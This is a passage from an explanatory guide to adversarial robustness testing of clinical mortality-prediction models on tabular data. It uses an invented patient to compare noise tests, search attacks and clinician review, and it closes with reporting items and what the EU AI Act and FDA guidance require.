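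If the limits are too wide, successful attacks tend to cluster at the edge of the allowed range, and clinicians judge that the altered records describe a sicker patient. If the limits are too narrow, the attack may fail even though ordinary repeated measurements in the hospital's data change the model's predictions. A tester can check for this by finding real patients with two results taken close together and comparing the model's predictions for each result.

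### Run random noise first

Testing with random noise can measure how often ordinary variation changes a prediction, but an attack can't. For the invented patient, 95% of repeated blood pressure readings are assumed to fall within 6 mmHg of the original systolic reading and 4 mmHg of the original diastolic reading. These limits are invented, and a hospital would need its own.

Her total rises above zero if at least two of the three measurements cross their thresholds.

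| Measurement | Recorded value | Threshold | Chance that a repeated measurement crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.4 mg/dL | above 1.45 | 31% |
| Systolic pressure | 118 mmHg | below 113.5 | 7% |
| Haemoglobin | 10.2 g/dL | below 10.05 | 37% |

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that at least two cross is 14%, so about one in seven repeated sets of measurements would change the prediction from survival to death.

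The software must recalculate derived columns, such as mean arterial pressure, before every prediction. A common mistake is to recalculate them only after the search, when the corrected values may change the model's answer back. When that happens, fewer successes remain than were counted during the search.

### Search harder until the result stops changing

After the noise test, the tester should run a search attack, and also a gradient attack if the model has a usable gradient. Both attacks should obey the rules between columns. The three trees have no usable gradient, so only the search attack applies here.

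The search finds that raising creatinine to 1.5 mg/dL and lowering haemoglobin to 10.0 g/dL brings the total to +0.6, which changes the prediction to death. Both values are within their limits, and the haemoglobin ratio falls by only 2%. The sum of squared changes is about 2.2, far below the cut-off of 11.1. The changed record is an ordinary repeated measurement, so survival is still the right prediction and the record is an adversarial example.

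Analytical variation alone can't bring creatinine to 1.5, but the search still succeeds by lowering systolic pressure to 113 and haemoglobin to 10.0, for a total of +0.4.

The size of the change in estimated risk matters, as well as whether the model's answer changes. A model with a 50% cut-off changes its answer when a patient's estimated risk moves from 49% to 51%, which may be harmless. In this example, the estimated risk rises from 23% to 65% if the total represents log-odds, as it does in many boosted-tree models.

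For a short record with tight limits, the tester can try every permitted combination. With laboratory values recorded to one decimal place, the patient could have 13 systolic pressures, 9 diastolic pressures, 3 creatinine values, 17 haemoglobin values and 55 haematocrit values. That makes at most 328,185 records, which a model making 10,000 predictions a second could score in 33 seconds. If none of them changed the prediction, the tester would have proved that it is stable within those limits.

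Longer records allow only a partial search, so the tester must decide when to stop. A reasonable rule is to keep doubling the number of predictions per record until robust accuracy barely changes over two doublings, and to repeat the search from different random starting points. Stopping too early can make a fragile model look robust, as happened with the RLN model tested on botnet data.

A result that has stopped changing can still be wrong if the search is stuck. The warning signs from earlier tests apply here too: robust accuracy that rises with wider limits, or a gradient attack that does less damage than a search without gradients. Two further checks can reveal a problem:

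- Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the budget, after which an attack should succeed on nearly every input.
- On a sample of short records, or on a tree model small enough for an exact solver, the search should find nearly all the failures that the exact method finds.

### Have clinicians review a sample

Clinicians should then compare a sample of original and altered records, without knowing which is which, and judge whether either patient is clearly sicker. The sample should include failed attacks, because the model may have kept its answer even though the altered record describes a much sicker patient. It should also include pairs of real measurements taken close together from stable patients. If reviewers judge one patient to be sicker in 20% of those pairs, a similar figure for the altered records is no evidence that the attack changed anyone's condition.

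If clinicians review a random sample of 100 successful attacks, the estimated share they accept has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Reviewing only the most striking examples is a common mistake. People tend to pick the attacks with the smallest changes, which clinicians are most likely to accept. The published share of genuine adversarial examples will then be too high, and a random sample should give a lower figure.

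### Questions that need other tests

An adversarial attack starts from a hospital's existing records and searches for small changes that most worsen the model's predictions. Many failures of clinical models have causes other than such changes.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| How often does ordinary error change a prediction? | Simulate measurement error, both independent and shared |
| What happens if a result is missing or late? | Remove values, or replace them with the previous ones |
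| What happens if coding habits change? | Recode a group of patients and compare predicted with actual deaths |
| Does the model work elsewhere, or next year? | Test it on other hospitals' patients and on later admissions |
| Does it react when a patient gets worse? | Make values clearly more dangerous and check the estimated risk |

Simulated errors should include ones that affect many patients at once. If an analyser reads every patient's creatinine 5% too high for a week, the hospital may see a sudden increase in predicted deaths. Some errors also shift results mainly in one direction. For example, red blood cells that break in the sample release potassium, which raises the measured level. Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues point out that their analyser couldn't detect this breakage, so mild cases may have added to the variation they measured.

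To simulate a missing result, testers can delete it and let the hospital's own software flag it as missing and fill in a value. When a result is late, the software may instead keep giving the model the previous one. For example, if creatinine rises overnight from 1.4 to 2.8 mg/dL and the new result is six hours late, the model keeps receiving 1.4 for those six hours. Testers can measure the effect by replaying past admissions, making each result available only from the time the laboratory released it.

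A change in how a hospital codes diagnoses can make predictions wrong even if no patient's health changes. Suppose a model has learned that 30% of patients coded as sepsis die. The hospital then starts using the same code for an equal number of patients with milder pneumonia, of whom 10% die. The death rate among patients coded as sepsis falls to 20%, but a model that relies on the code alone still predicts 30%. An attack that swaps codes one patient at a time doesn't reveal that the average prediction is now too high.

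Searching for adversarial examples around one hospital's past records can't replace testing on new patients and on data from other hospitals and later years, which expose the model to changes that nobody thought to simulate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that performance may fall with new populations, institutions and data, and calls for independent external validation and prospective studies, which follow new patients as they arrive.

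The three-tree model shows why a test for deteriorating patients is also necessary. If the patient's creatinine rises to 10 mg/dL and nothing else changes, her total is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the model still predicts survival. Yet it predicts death when her creatinine is 1.5 and her haemoglobin is 10.0. Its prediction can change because of measurement error but stay the same when her creatinine indicates kidney failure. An attack limited to small changes would find only the first problem. Pias and colleagues found a similar lack of response to deterioration in trained mortality models.

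### How much weight to give adversarial search

Adversarial search is worth keeping mainly because it can find rare combinations of values that make a model fail. Suppose a model fails only when four independent measurements each fall in a particular tenth of their allowed range. If noise spreads the values evenly, about one simulated record in 10,000 will trigger the failure. A thousand simulations would have less than a 10% chance of finding it, and the tester would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the model's score changes as each measurement approaches the dangerous range, a search that follows those changes could find the failure in far fewer predictions. These failures can also point to software faults, such as a mishandled missing-value flag.

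The same example shows why the search shouldn't be the main test. For the invented patient, the three-tree model gives a different answer in one out of seven repeated measurements, while another model might do so in one out of 10,000. A successful attack counts as one failure for each model, although the first would cause far more errors on a ward. A hospital choosing between them needs the noise test because it measures how often the answer changes.

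Adversarial search also involves more debatable choices than testing on new patients, because its result can change with the limits, the rules, the search effort and the clinicians' judgement. A prospective study has problems too, such as treatment that changes the outcome, but it uses real records and observed outcomes. Adversarial search deserves more weight where someone has a motive to manipulate the model, as with insurance claims, because an attacker will look for the rare failure and use it repeatedly.

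### What to report

Dyrmishi and colleagues list eight practical considerations for attacks on tables: success, computing cost, transfer to other models, validity, unchanged meaning, plausibility, performance against defences, and suitable data. Silva and colleagues' tool also records how long each attack takes and which predicted classes change into which others. For a clinical model, readers need enough detail to recalculate the main result under different assumptions. A report should therefore state:

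- the question, who could change the record and what they know about the model
- the hospitals, years and number of patients, the share with each outcome, and how the software fills in missing values
- which columns can change, how the software scales them, and how much of the budget a change of category uses
- every rule, and the share of unaltered records that satisfy all of them
- the limit for each column, where it comes from, and the patients and time interval behind it
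- the attacks and their settings, the number of predictions per record, and the results at each level of effort
- how many patients the test attacked, how many predictions changed, how many of those came from invalid records, and how many the clinicians rejected
- how far the estimated risks moved, as well as how many answers changed
- the result of random noise within the same limits
- accuracy on unaltered records for each outcome separately, the share of death predictions that were correct, and how well predicted risks matched actual death rates.

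The last item guards against the models described earlier that appeared robust because they predicted death for nearly everyone.

### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which covers much of what the noise and missing-value tests examine. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data. Developers must state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used.

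An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that device. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for such products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Existing EU medical device law continues to apply in the meantime.

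The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It describes what developers should include when they apply to market a device, such as the data they used, performance in relevant groups of patients, and plans for monitoring the device in use. Its cybersecurity section lists model evasion, another term for attacks with adversarial examples, among the threats to consider. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

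Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's draft specifies an attack for testing tabular models, a distance measure, a limit on how far an attack may change creatinine, or a minimum robust accuracy. Article 15 instead requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. A developer could therefore run an attack designed for images on a patient table and call the result a robustness test, and a reviewer would have to judge from the reported details whether the test was meaningful.
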